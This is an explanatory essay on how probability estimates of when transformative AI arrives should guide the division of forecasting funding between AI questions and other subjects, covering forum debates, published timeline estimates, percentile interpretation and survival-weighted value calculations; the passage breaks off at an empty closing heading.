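# How probability estimates of transformative AI timelines should shape the allocation of forecasting effort

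## The choice between forecasting AI and forecasting everything else

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgement, often pooled across many people, to put probabilities on future events, and later checking those probabilities against what happened. Its subjects include elections, wars, epidemics, the results of aid programmes and the progress of artificial intelligence. Money and skilled forecasters' time are limited, so anyone who pays for forecasts or makes them has to decide how to divide effort between AI and everything else.

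Choosing between forecasting AI and forecasting everything else is a budgeting problem. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has paid one firm, Good Judgment Inc., $150,000 for forecasts about H5N1 bird flu, $75,500 for forecasts about COVID-19 and $231,000 for a forecasting review of power-seeking AI (AI systems that try to gain influence nobody meant them to have). The forecasts for the two diseases together cost almost as much as the AI review. Some people in the field think the right split depends largely on the probability that superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. If that probability is sizeable, they argue, most of the effort should go to AI.

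### The basic terms

Judgmental forecasting differs from weather forecasting and financial modelling, which rely mostly on large sets of structured data. The *Request for Proposals* for forecasting tools from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives nuclear war as a case where forecasters have to use judgement, because there is no historical record to fit a model to. Judgmental forecasts can still be checked for calibration, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

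Forecasters work in several formats. In a tournament, many people answer the same list of questions and the organisers score them for accuracy. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. In a prediction market, such as those on the website Manifold, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts without any trading. In an expert panel, a smaller group of specialists give estimates, often read one another's reasons, and revise.

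AI forecasting covers questions about the capabilities, adoption, effects and risks of AI. General forecasting covers every other subject and work to improve forecasting methods for all subjects. The distinction depends on the subject of the question, so using an AI to forecast elections counts as general forecasting.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined level of AI arrives. People usually report it by percentiles. If someone's 15th percentile is 2027, she thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will reach that level by 2027. Her 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which she thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached it.

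In an AI forecast, the level of AI being predicted matters as much as the date. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though writers set the threshold differently. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than the best people at essentially all intellectual work. ASI is a higher bar than AGI, so a consistent forecaster cannot expect it sooner.

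### The exchange of 2024

On 19 February 2024 Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grantmaking area. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) introduced the team as himself and Javier Prieto. Until then the foundation's AI governance team had handled forecasting grants. The new team had a wider brief, to improve high-stakes decisions in general through forecasting, and it invited projects for both halves of the foundation, global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks.

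The same announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources, as *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024). Much of the response was sceptical. One of the most popular comments asked for a robust case that forecasting deserved charitable money at all. Tereick replied on 29 February that the basic case was simple, since more accurate information leads to better decisions, and that forecasting had taken only about 1% of the foundation's spending. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* raised the complaint again in 2026.

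Eli Lifland, who was then researching AI forecasting, joined the discussion on 8 March. He thought most of the foundation's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. Partly because of his ASI timeline, he wrote, "I'm most excited about forecasting grants that are closely related to AI", though he was not very confident that every grant outside AI fell below the bar. He initially gave about a 10% chance of ASI by 2027 and a median in the late 2030s. He later corrected the 10% to roughly 15% but did not change his recommendation.

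Among the kinds of grant he favoured, Lifland ranked AI products that help people forecast and reason first. Below them he put careful estimates of AI dangers by people with AI expertise or an exceptional forecasting record, then large-prize tournaments on AI questions, then the drafting of questions that would pin down disagreements among AI safety researchers. A health ministry could use one of the top-ranked products to forecast bird flu, so these products count as general forecasting under the definition above. Even for Lifland, who made the timeline argument, the grants "closely related to AI" were therefore not the same as the grants "about AI".

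Ozzie Gooen, who works in forecasting, replied the next day. He shared Lifland's doubts about many existing grants but was more hopeful about "epistemic infrastructure", his term for the tools and institutions that help people work out what is true and what to do. This includes forecasting, and he thought a funder who considered only forecasting would be looking too narrowly. He also thought the comparison with AI safety was unfair, because AI safety had had more time to mature and attract good people. By his rough count, only about 30 people worked full-time on the technical side of forecasting in organisations that effective altruists could fund. If he had $50 million to spend, he would first fund research into which parts of the area deserved the rest.

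This reflected a disagreement about how much confidence to place in current decisions. In the thread under Tereick's post, Gooen wrote that he did not particularly trust the effective altruism movement's current decisions, though he did not claim that he could do better. Because the decisions were very large, he worried about the movement committing fully to its best guess and neglecting ways to find out whether that guess was wrong. He suggested that the movement might spend 5 to 30% of its resources on evaluation, forecasting and similar internal research, with perhaps a fifth of that, or 1 to 6% of the total, going to the development of better methods. His argument does not depend on long timelines, since a funder who expects ASI soon may still be wrong about which AI projects help.

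Lifland answered that people learn a great deal by trying things and adjusting, and that research into priorities often turns out to be less valuable than it first looked. He added that progress in AI makes AI-based forecasting tools more promising but also shortens timelines, and short timelines favour spending directly on AI safety research and governance. A short timeline may therefore move money out of forecasting altogether.

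Lifland and Gooen then recorded a longer conversation. On 11 March, just after they had talked, Lifland conceded in the thread that his tone had probably been a little too harsh on projects outside AI. The recording was posted on 25 March as Gooen and Lifland's *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?* (2024), and in a comment on it Lifland listed where he now thought his arguments were weak. He still thought that short timelines make general forecasting much less valuable, but he now said their implications for AI forecasting were unclear.

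Lifland gave a consideration on each side. If ASI is close, the effects of forecasting work have less time to compound. A trained team, a tested method or an official's habit of consulting forecasts gains value each year, and an early arrival leaves fewer of those years, whether the team works on AI or on elections. But forecasters working close to ASI's arrival have more information and are nearer to the most important decisions. A year before ASI, they can study systems much like the ones that will matter, which nobody could do ten years before. Lifland did not say which consideration mattered more. He did say that short timelines also reduce the value of some kinds of AI forecasting, which is a retreat from the position of 8 March, when the same timeline was a reason to favour AI grants as a group.

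### Three claims in one sentence

Lifland's original sentence is persuasive because it runs together three claims that a funder ought to check one at a time:

- General forecasting has less time to pay off if ASI comes early.
- Decisions about AI matter more than other decisions.
- Forecasts about AI can improve those decisions.

We can use a timeline directly to estimate how much time general forecasting has left. It helps us judge the importance of AI decisions only if we also have views about what ASI would do. It is almost no help in judging whether a forecast would improve anyone's decision.

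A timeline alone can't settle whether to forecast AI or something else, because it doesn't include the chance that a forecast will improve a decision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a general forecasting project has a 10% chance of improving a decision worth 100 units, so it is worth 10 units if nothing interrupts it. Suppose also, harshly, that the arrival of ASI would wipe out its value. On Lifland's 2024 timeline, the project keeps about 85% of its expected value, or 8.5 units, if it pays off just after 2027, and about half, or 5 units, if it pays off in the late 2030s. Now suppose an AI forecast has a 0.3% chance of improving a decision worth 1,000 units. It is worth 3 units, which is less than the general project on either date. If that chance were 2% instead, the AI forecast would be worth 20 units, which is more than the general project on either date.

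Figures of this kind can easily be low. An AI company may have already committed to a release date that no forecast would change. A regulator may receive a good probability but have no power to act on it. The question may also have no bearing on anyone's decisions. Coefficient Giving asks that forecasts guide action, and it points out that a candidate's rise from 45% to 60% in an election forecast has no clear policy implication for most people, however much the election matters. The same is true of many AI questions. A forecast of next year's top score on a test of AI ability may concern a very important trend without changing what any reader does.

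Lifland himself had proposed much the same standard in an earlier essay, *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, where he wrote that forecasts have impact to the extent that they directly affect important decisions. His examples included whether AI safety researchers should prepare more for a fast or a slow final stage of AI progress, and how Open Philanthropy should divide its grants within global health and development. By that standard, an AI question has no automatic advantage over a well-chosen question about health grants.

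The claim about AI decisions can also be false for a particular funder. A foundation that buys vaccines has no AI decision to make, and a forecast of this winter's flu is useful within months, so a 15% chance of ASI by some later date barely reduces its value. Such a foundation could accept Lifland's timeline and have no reason to change its forecasting budget. A foundation that thinks AI decisions matter enormously but doubts that forecasts can improve them should move its money into AI work other than forecasting.

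Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts do change decisions. Habryka, who also commented under Tereick's post, said that forecasts of AI timelines had mattered to the decisions of many people in the movement, and guessed that no other research intervention had shifted more altruistic money in the preceding few years. Even if he is right, the money may not have moved to better uses. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to quick crowd estimates, because "AI timelines forecasting" includes long research reports as well.

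### Whether a long report counts as forecasting

Lifland used "forecasting" narrowly to mean tournaments, markets and platforms where many people each spend a little time on a question and have little incentive to explain themselves in depth. He left out grants to Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, because they seemed to him more about AI than forecasting.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, drew the boundary much more widely the following month. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (Schwarz, 2024) argued that forecasters' reasons and models are often more useful than their final number, and that the usual formats waste them. Tournaments need dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, so nobody has time to study any one of them in depth. Even in a project built around a single large question about AI catastrophe,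 he noted, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or under an hour and a half each. By comparison, Schwarz had recently spent half a day on one court case that he considered easy.

Lifland, posting as elifland, agreed with much of this but disliked the label "forecasting". He objected that almost any intellectual task would count as forecasting if it only had to end in a number, and he preferred to call the deeper work research. Tereick suggested that reasoning counts as forecasting if it is mostly tightly linked to the numerical forecast. Lifland then asked about two long studies associated with Open Philanthropy. *Bio Anchors* uses the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI to estimate when it might arrive, and Tom Davidson's study models how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Lifland thought both seemed to pass Tereick's test, but he doubted that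 the forecasting programme would fund anything like them.

A foundation that counts such studies as AI forecasting has to add part of its AI research budget to its AI forecasting total, and may find that it already favours AI more heavily than its forecasting grants suggest. The boundary also limits what Lifland's recommendation can support, because that recommendation ranked grants for quick, pooled estimates and the tools around them. Schwarz reports that, for AI, Lifland thought there was a greater need for deep research into specific topics.

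## Reading a timeline estimate: which event, which percentile, whose number

Estimates from 2026 put the median date for AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2028 to the middle of the century. Part of the gap reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but the forecasters are also predicting different events under different conditions. A funder needs to check which event and conditions each estimate assumes before using its date to plan a budget.

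### The event

The most detailed public estimates come from AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Lifland now works there too. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent about a year later.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of narrower milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by "AGI" when it charts its past forecasts. ASI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

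Someone who fears that AI will make general forecasting obsolete should look mainly at the later milestones, because an AI company could dismiss all its programmers while a health ministry still needed flu forecasts. The later milestones might follow quickly, since Kokotajlo put the median gap between automated coder and ASI at about a year and a half, and Lifland put it at two years. But Lifland also gave a 40% chance that the gap would last three years or more, long enough for many forecasts to be useful.

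A person can also expect one milestone sooner than another forecaster does and a different milestone later. One commenter under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong said they expected the automated coder a little sooner than Lifland did and expert-level AI a little later, so asking whether that person has "short timelines" gets no useful answer.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The two events sound similar, but the medians are 69 years apart. The researchers' answers also changed a great deal depending on whether they gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

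Metaculus has two AGI questions, one for "weakly general AI" and one for the "first general AI system". Each resolves when a system meets a list of published conditions. This makes the questions checkable, but in the comments under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a user called fergusq argued that a system that clearly lacks general intelligence could meet all the conditions in Metaculus's definition of AGI. The question might then resolve too early. It might also never resolve, because the conditions are ambiguous. The Metaculus date is a forecast of when the listed conditions will be met, so a funder still has to judge how closely they match the AI that would affect the budget.

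LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel on AI, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel forecasts when most panellists will agree that such a system exists. That date could fall well after the system arrives, because experts can take a long time to agree.

### Conditions, dates and methods

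In August 2026, AI Futures Project changed what its forecasts mean. They now give the date at which a milestone would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't.

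The new form suits people who work on AI policy, because they want to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a funder of flu forecasts wants to know what will actually happen. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 on the full-speed condition. If the funder thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past that date, the funder's own probability is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

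An estimate's publication date can also mislead. AI Impacts published a survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Their answers are evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2024, before they had seen the coding agents whose rapid improvement moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts in the spring of 2026.

A forecaster's estimates over many years need similar care, because the event being forecast can change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's AGI median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then later to December 2030 by January 2026. However, his November 2020 entry was a forecast of a "point of no return", and his November 2023 entry concerned the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The direction of the series is clear enough, but a shift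 of a year or two could come from a change of event.

Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then later to 2035 by November 2025. His group said the later change came more from better modelling than from new evidence, and that the largest correction was to how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

It is also worth seeing how a forecaster arrives at a date. For its August update, AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the automated coder in three ways. One extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and another extrapolates AI company revenue. The group's favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

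months to arrival = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of roughly May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure, though. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. If we start from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and keep his other inputs, the date moves to the spring of 2030. If we keep his uplift of 2 but shorten the doubling time to three and a half months, the date moves to November 2027. The method is easy to follow, but its result can change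 by more than two years depending on inputs that well-informed people dispute.

### Modes and medians

*AI 2027* also shows how easily readers can mistake a published year for a forecast that nobody made. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team saw 2027 as roughly the most likely year (the mode of their distributions) for AI to automate basically all human work. It was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's writers suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which is about the 20th percentile when dates are ordered from earliest to latest.

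Timeline forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, so the mode tends to come before the median. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI peaked in 2028, but he gave only about a 27% chance of AGI by then.

Several newspapers confused the mode with the median when AI Futures Project published its new model. The group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. The newspapers had also treated the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years.

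### The latest estimates

By April 2026, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland had brought their automated coder medians forward by more than a year, mainly because AI's coding ability had grown faster than they expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

The table also includes LEAP's results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and the dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

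| Source and date | Event | Estimate | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Earlier, from late 2029; slightly earlier again in August |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Earlier, from early 2032; slightly earlier again in August |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder, at full technical speed | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | His first forecast |
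| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI matching top experts | Median about mid-2029 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI matching top experts | Median about mid-2033 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum | ASI | 10th percentile 2027; 90th percentile 2195 | Single reading |
| Lifland, as quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum | ASI | 10th percentile 2028; 90th percentile 2165 | Single reading |
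| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Single reading |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | If before 2100, median 2047 | Single reading |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Much earlier over the long run |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Much earlier over the long run |
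| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | Earlier than in 2022 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | All occupations fully automatable | Median 2116 | Earlier, from 2164 in 2022 |

The long-run trend is towards earlier dates. Over one five-year stretch, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later through most of 2025.

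### From a conditional median to an unconditional one

LEAP's median of 2050 is easy to misread. It applies only if AGI arrives, and the panel agrees that it has arrived, before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. To find the probability of AGI by 2050, we multiply the chance that it comes before 2100 by the chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median must be later than 2050. It is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. LEAP's two summary figures aren't enough to determine that date. It would be about 2062 if the remaining conditional probability were spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, and earlier if more of it fell soon after 2050.

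This is an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across a panel and may come from different people. In an invented panel of three, Ana gives AGI a 99% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2035. Ben gives it 80%, with a conditional median of 2070, and Carl gives it 20%, with a conditional median of 2050. The panel medians are 80% and 2050, which again give 80% × 50% = 40%. But Carl's estimate for AGI by 2050 is only 10%, Ben's might be 25%, and Ana's would be over 50%, so the median is 25%. It would be better to calculate each panellist's probability of AGI by 2050 first and then take the median.

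In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. That puts him at 94% by that date, compared with about 40% for LEAP, though the events differ somewhat. Comparing his median of 2030 with LEAP's 2050 would understate the disagreement.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP also describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks which one a future panel would choose as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. On average, experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, leaving about half for the moderate one.

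A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario already describes AGI, or something very near it. In that scenario, AI largely automates several kinds of work, including research assistance, software engineering and customer service. If that counts as slow progress, someone who expects much less has no suitable option, and the choice of scenarios may push everyone's answers upward.

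Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, thought the objection overstated. Panellists were choosing the best match, so those who expected less than the slow scenario could still pick it. He read that scenario as describing AI that does some of the tasks in each job without replacing workers, and he thought most of the abilities it described were close to what AI could already do in 2025. Other survey questions let experts predict very low capabilities or very little effect on society. He argued that a large framing effect would have to show up in those answers too, or produce a mismatch between them and the scenario answers, and he didn't think there was one.

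He conceded that the wording could have been better, perhaps with an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios. He also agreed that one summary in the report was slightly inaccurate, and he did not claim that the answers ruled out a framing effect.

His best argument is the comparison with other questions, because it could have contradicted him. His point about the best match is weaker. It explains which answer a sceptic would choose, but it also means that the 28% includes both people who expect the slow scenario and people who expect much less, so a funder should read it as "slow progress or slower". The dispute does not directly affect the 80% and 2050 figures, which come from a different question.

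### What each percentile is for

The 10th percentile matters for urgent preparation. Suppose a government needs eighteen months to write and rehearse a plan for an AI emergency, and the 10th percentile for the AI in question is a year away. Then there is at least a 10% chance that the plan will come too late. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to have no plan, but the government cannot work out the risk from a median alone.

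A median supports few decisions by itself. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2032 while one gives a 2% chance of transformative AI arriving in the next two years and the other gives 25%, so they should prepare very differently. If the median year passes without transformative AI, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance.

The 90th percentile matters for slow investments, such as training a generation of forecasters or building a new research field. In December 2025, Lifland's 90th percentile for the automated coder was 2085, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a median of mid-2032. He therefore saw a one-in-ten chance that it would still not exist in 2085, almost sixty years later. A funder who shared his view could not dismiss a project just because it would take twenty years.

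For most projects, the relevant figure is the chance that the event will not have happened by the time the project produces results. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI arriving at 28% during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. That left a 72% chance of reaching January 2029 without AGI, a 37% chance of reaching January 2033 and a 24% chance of reaching January 2037. A funder could not have worked out these chances from his median of late 2030 alone.

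According to a claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo and Lifland each have more than a century between their 10th and 90th percentiles for ASI. The quoted years are 2027 and 2195 for Kokotajlo, a gap of 168 years, and 2028 and 2165 for Lifland, a gap of 137 years.

Lifland's range is believable. ASI cannot arrive before the automated coder, so in December 2025 his 90th percentile for ASI had to be 2085 or later. He also thought progress between the two might be slow.

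Kokotajlo's 90th percentile of 2195 is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. It implies a 10% chance of no ASI by then, but he put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at only 6%. At least four of the ten percentage points must therefore come from futures in which AGI arrives by 2050 and ASI still has not arrived by 2195. That could happen if progress stalls, but it is an odd view for someone who expected the path from automated coder to ASI to take about a year and a half. The group publishes both its model's raw output and its forecasters' considered views, and the quoted figure may well come from the model. So the claim is probably right about Lifland and doubtful about Kokotajlo. For a grant that has to produce results by 2040, the difference between 2085 and 2195 hardly matters.

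### Combining forecasters who disagree

A funder could pick the forecaster who seems most convincing, but this throws away whatever the others know. It is usually better to average them, and the thing to average is the probability at each date. Here are two invented forecasters with equal weight:

| By the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
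| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 2035 | 75% | 15% | 45% |
| 2040 | 85% | 30% | 57.5% |
| 2050 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

The forecasters' medians are 2030 and 2050. Averaging those dates gives 2040, but the averaged probabilities pass 50% around 2037. The error is more serious at the early end. The early forecaster's 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and the late forecaster's is some time in 2033, so their average is late 2030. A funder who used that date would believe there was a 10% chance of arrival by then, when the averaged probability is already close to 27%. Averaging dates hides much of the early risk because the late forecaster's date pulls the average back, even though the funder gives the early forecast half the weight.

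AI Futures Project does something similar with its three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. Each forecaster assigns weights to the methods, and the model combines the results in a weighted mixture. In an earlier review of timeline models, Epoch AI published its staff's subjective weights and warned that the weights did not necessarily reflect the staff's overall views.

The weights can change the combined estimate substantially. On the rough figures above, Kokotajlo gives AGI a 94% chance by 2050 and LEAP gives it about 40%. Equal weights produce 67%, while giving LEAP three times Kokotajlo's weight produces 53.5%. This calculation also treats two definitions of AGI as one. Including an automated coder date, or a forecast that assumes full technical speed, would make the result even harder to interpret.

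A good record on short-term AI questions might justify giving a forecaster's timeline limited extra weight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who expects scores to rise quickly can still have a long timeline if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and next year's scores would not settle whether they are right about that.

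Funders should also avoid counting the same opinion several times. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. His doubling time for coding uplift is also based partly on Lifland's judgement, so averaging the two men's estimates counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

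Waiting for the forecasters to agree does not look promising. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was now less than two and a half years away, yet his forecast and Lifland's had not converged. Lifland replied that the gap in years had stayed about the same and agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

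## How much early arrival reduces the value of general forecasting

A funder can run the same calculation on any timeline, so it doesn't have to wait for Kokotajlo and Lifland to agree. The argument is that general forecasting loses its value once AI has transformed the world. For example, a ministry that has learned to use flu forecasts gains nothing more from them if AI has since ended flu or replaced the ministry. If that is right, each year's benefit should be weighted by the probability that the year comes before transformative AI.

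### The survival calculation

Let b(t) be the benefit a project produces in year t, and S(t) the survival probability, meaning the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. If the project is worth nothing after arrival:

expected value = Σ b(t) × S(t)

Suppose a project produces 10 units of value at the end of each of the next three years, and the chances of reaching those dates without transformative AI are 87%, 76% and 66%. Its expected value is 8.7 + 7.6 + 6.6 = 22.9 units instead of 30.

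Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, applied the same weighting to global health and animal charities. His model divides money between "fast" projects, which do all their good in the first year, and "slow" ones, which build up a stock of benefits that gradually fades. In one run, the fast projects did five times as much good as the slow ones in their first year but only a quarter as much in the long term. When Cook changed only the median date for AGI, from 2040 to 2030, more of the money went to fast projects. He warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs and meant only as an illustration.

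The same goes for the three curves below. They are illustrations, and nobody has published them as forecasts.

The fast curve has a median of five years and a constant yearly hazard of 12.9%, which is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. The curve is close to what Kokotajlo believed about AGI in early 2026. He put the chances of AGI not arriving within three, seven and eleven years at 72%, 37% and 24%, and the curve gives 66%, 38% and 22%.

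The middle curve passes through Lifland's 2024 estimates for ASI, taken as 15% after 3.5 years and 50% after 14. It is lognormal: the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which produces a long tail of late dates. The 15th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.036 standard deviations below its middle, so the spread is ln(14 ÷ 3.5) ÷ 1.036, or about 1.34. The survival probability is then

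S(t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − ln 14) ÷ 1.34]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given point.

The slow curve also has a constant hazard, 2.1% a year, which gives a 40% chance of arrival by year 24. This roughly matches the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that LEAP's figures imply.

If a project's benefits arrive evenly over some period, the share that survives is the average of S(t) over that period. For the fast curve over ten years, the average is (1 − 0.25) ÷ (10 × 0.1386), or 54%, where 0.1386 is ln 2 ÷ 5.

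| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no arrival by year 2 | 76% | 93% | 96% |
| Chance of no arrival by year 5 | 50% | 78% | 90% |
| Chance of no arrival by year 10 | 25% | 60% | 81% |
| Chance of no arrival by year 15 | 13% | 48% | 73% |
| Value left if benefits come in years 0 to 2 | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Value left if benefits come in years 0 to 10 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Value left if benefits come in years 5 to 15 | 27% | 61% | 81% |

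### Quick projects and slow ones

The timing of the benefits matters about as much as the choice of forecaster. On the fast curve, forecasts that officials use over the next two years keep 87% of their value, while a training programme that pays off in years 5 to 15 keeps 27%. The training programme would have to produce 3.2 times the total benefit for the same money to be the better buy. That multiple falls to 1.6 on the middle curve and 1.2 on the slow curve.

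The 87% is probably too low, if anything. A constant hazard makes next year the single most likely year for AI to arrive, and few forecasters believe that. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, made a similar point about the charity evaluator GiveWell, which discounted future benefits by 4% a year. Of that, 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some major event would change the world. OscarD took a median of 2040 for transformative AI, then 18 years off, and solved for the yearly chance that would produce it:

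1 − 2^(−1/18) = 3.8%

He thought a proper model would replace the constant rate with the chance that no major change has happened by each year, which is S(t). In his rough version, raising GiveWell's total rate from 4% to 7% cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of its deworming charities, whose benefits arrive slowly, by 45 to 46%.

Animal advocates have had the same argument. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, looked at an estimate that companies' welfare commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. With a discount for AI that they called oversimplified, the median fell to nine years. They strongly favoured some such adjustment, even a crude discount of 10% a year. Applied to forecasting, that discount would leave 62% of the value of the project whose benefits come in years 0 to 10 and 37% of the value of the one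 whose benefits come in years 5 to 15.

Slow forecasting projects often depend on becoming more useful over time. Suppose a trained team's usefulness grows by 10% a year. After allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives, the expected benefit still rises by nearly 8% a year on the slow curve. On the fast curve it falls by about 4% a year, so waiting for the team to mature is no longer worthwhile.

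The loss also depends on how the funder pays for the work, which the table leaves out. A health agency that buys forecasts by annual subscription can cancel when they stop being useful. On the fast curve it expects to receive only 54% of ten years of benefits but also to pay only about 54% of ten years of fees, so early arrival hardly changes what it gets for each dollar. But a funder who spends a million dollars now to found an institute can't get the money back if transformative AI arrives in year four. The discount is therefore largest for founding institutions, training forecasters, and long studies of method, because that spending has to come years before the benefits.

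At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has cited rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for spending faster. It halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health and wellbeing grants, from about 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times. It also continued to expand its AI work. A foundation can respond to a short timeline by spending its health budget sooner as well as by moving money to AI.

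None of this rules out slow projects. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term*, a short draft about animal welfare, argues that few people put the chance of the world staying broadly the same for ten years below 10%, so a long-term project worth more than five times a short-term one should still win. Five is the right multiple only if the short-term project also loses half its value; if the short-term project is safe, the long-term one needs to be worth ten times as much. But the draft is right that AI adds to a discount that slow projects already faced. If a training programme depends on a patient funder, a friendly ministry and a good director, and each has a 95% chance of lasting through any given year, the chance that all three last ten years is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, before accounting for AI. Many plans for new forecasting institutions were already weak for this reason.

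The draft also discusses option value. If wild animal welfare lost all its funding, the field might close, which would be a significant loss even if there were only a 10% chance of its methods still being relevant over the next twenty years. Similarly, on the middle curve there is a 39% chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after twenty years, and a funder who had let every experienced forecasting team disband would then have to rebuild from nothing. That justifies keeping a few teams going, but not much more, because the survival calculation already counts the benefits those teams would produce in late-arrival worlds and leaves out only the cost of rebuilding.

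### Why the percentiles don't put AI first

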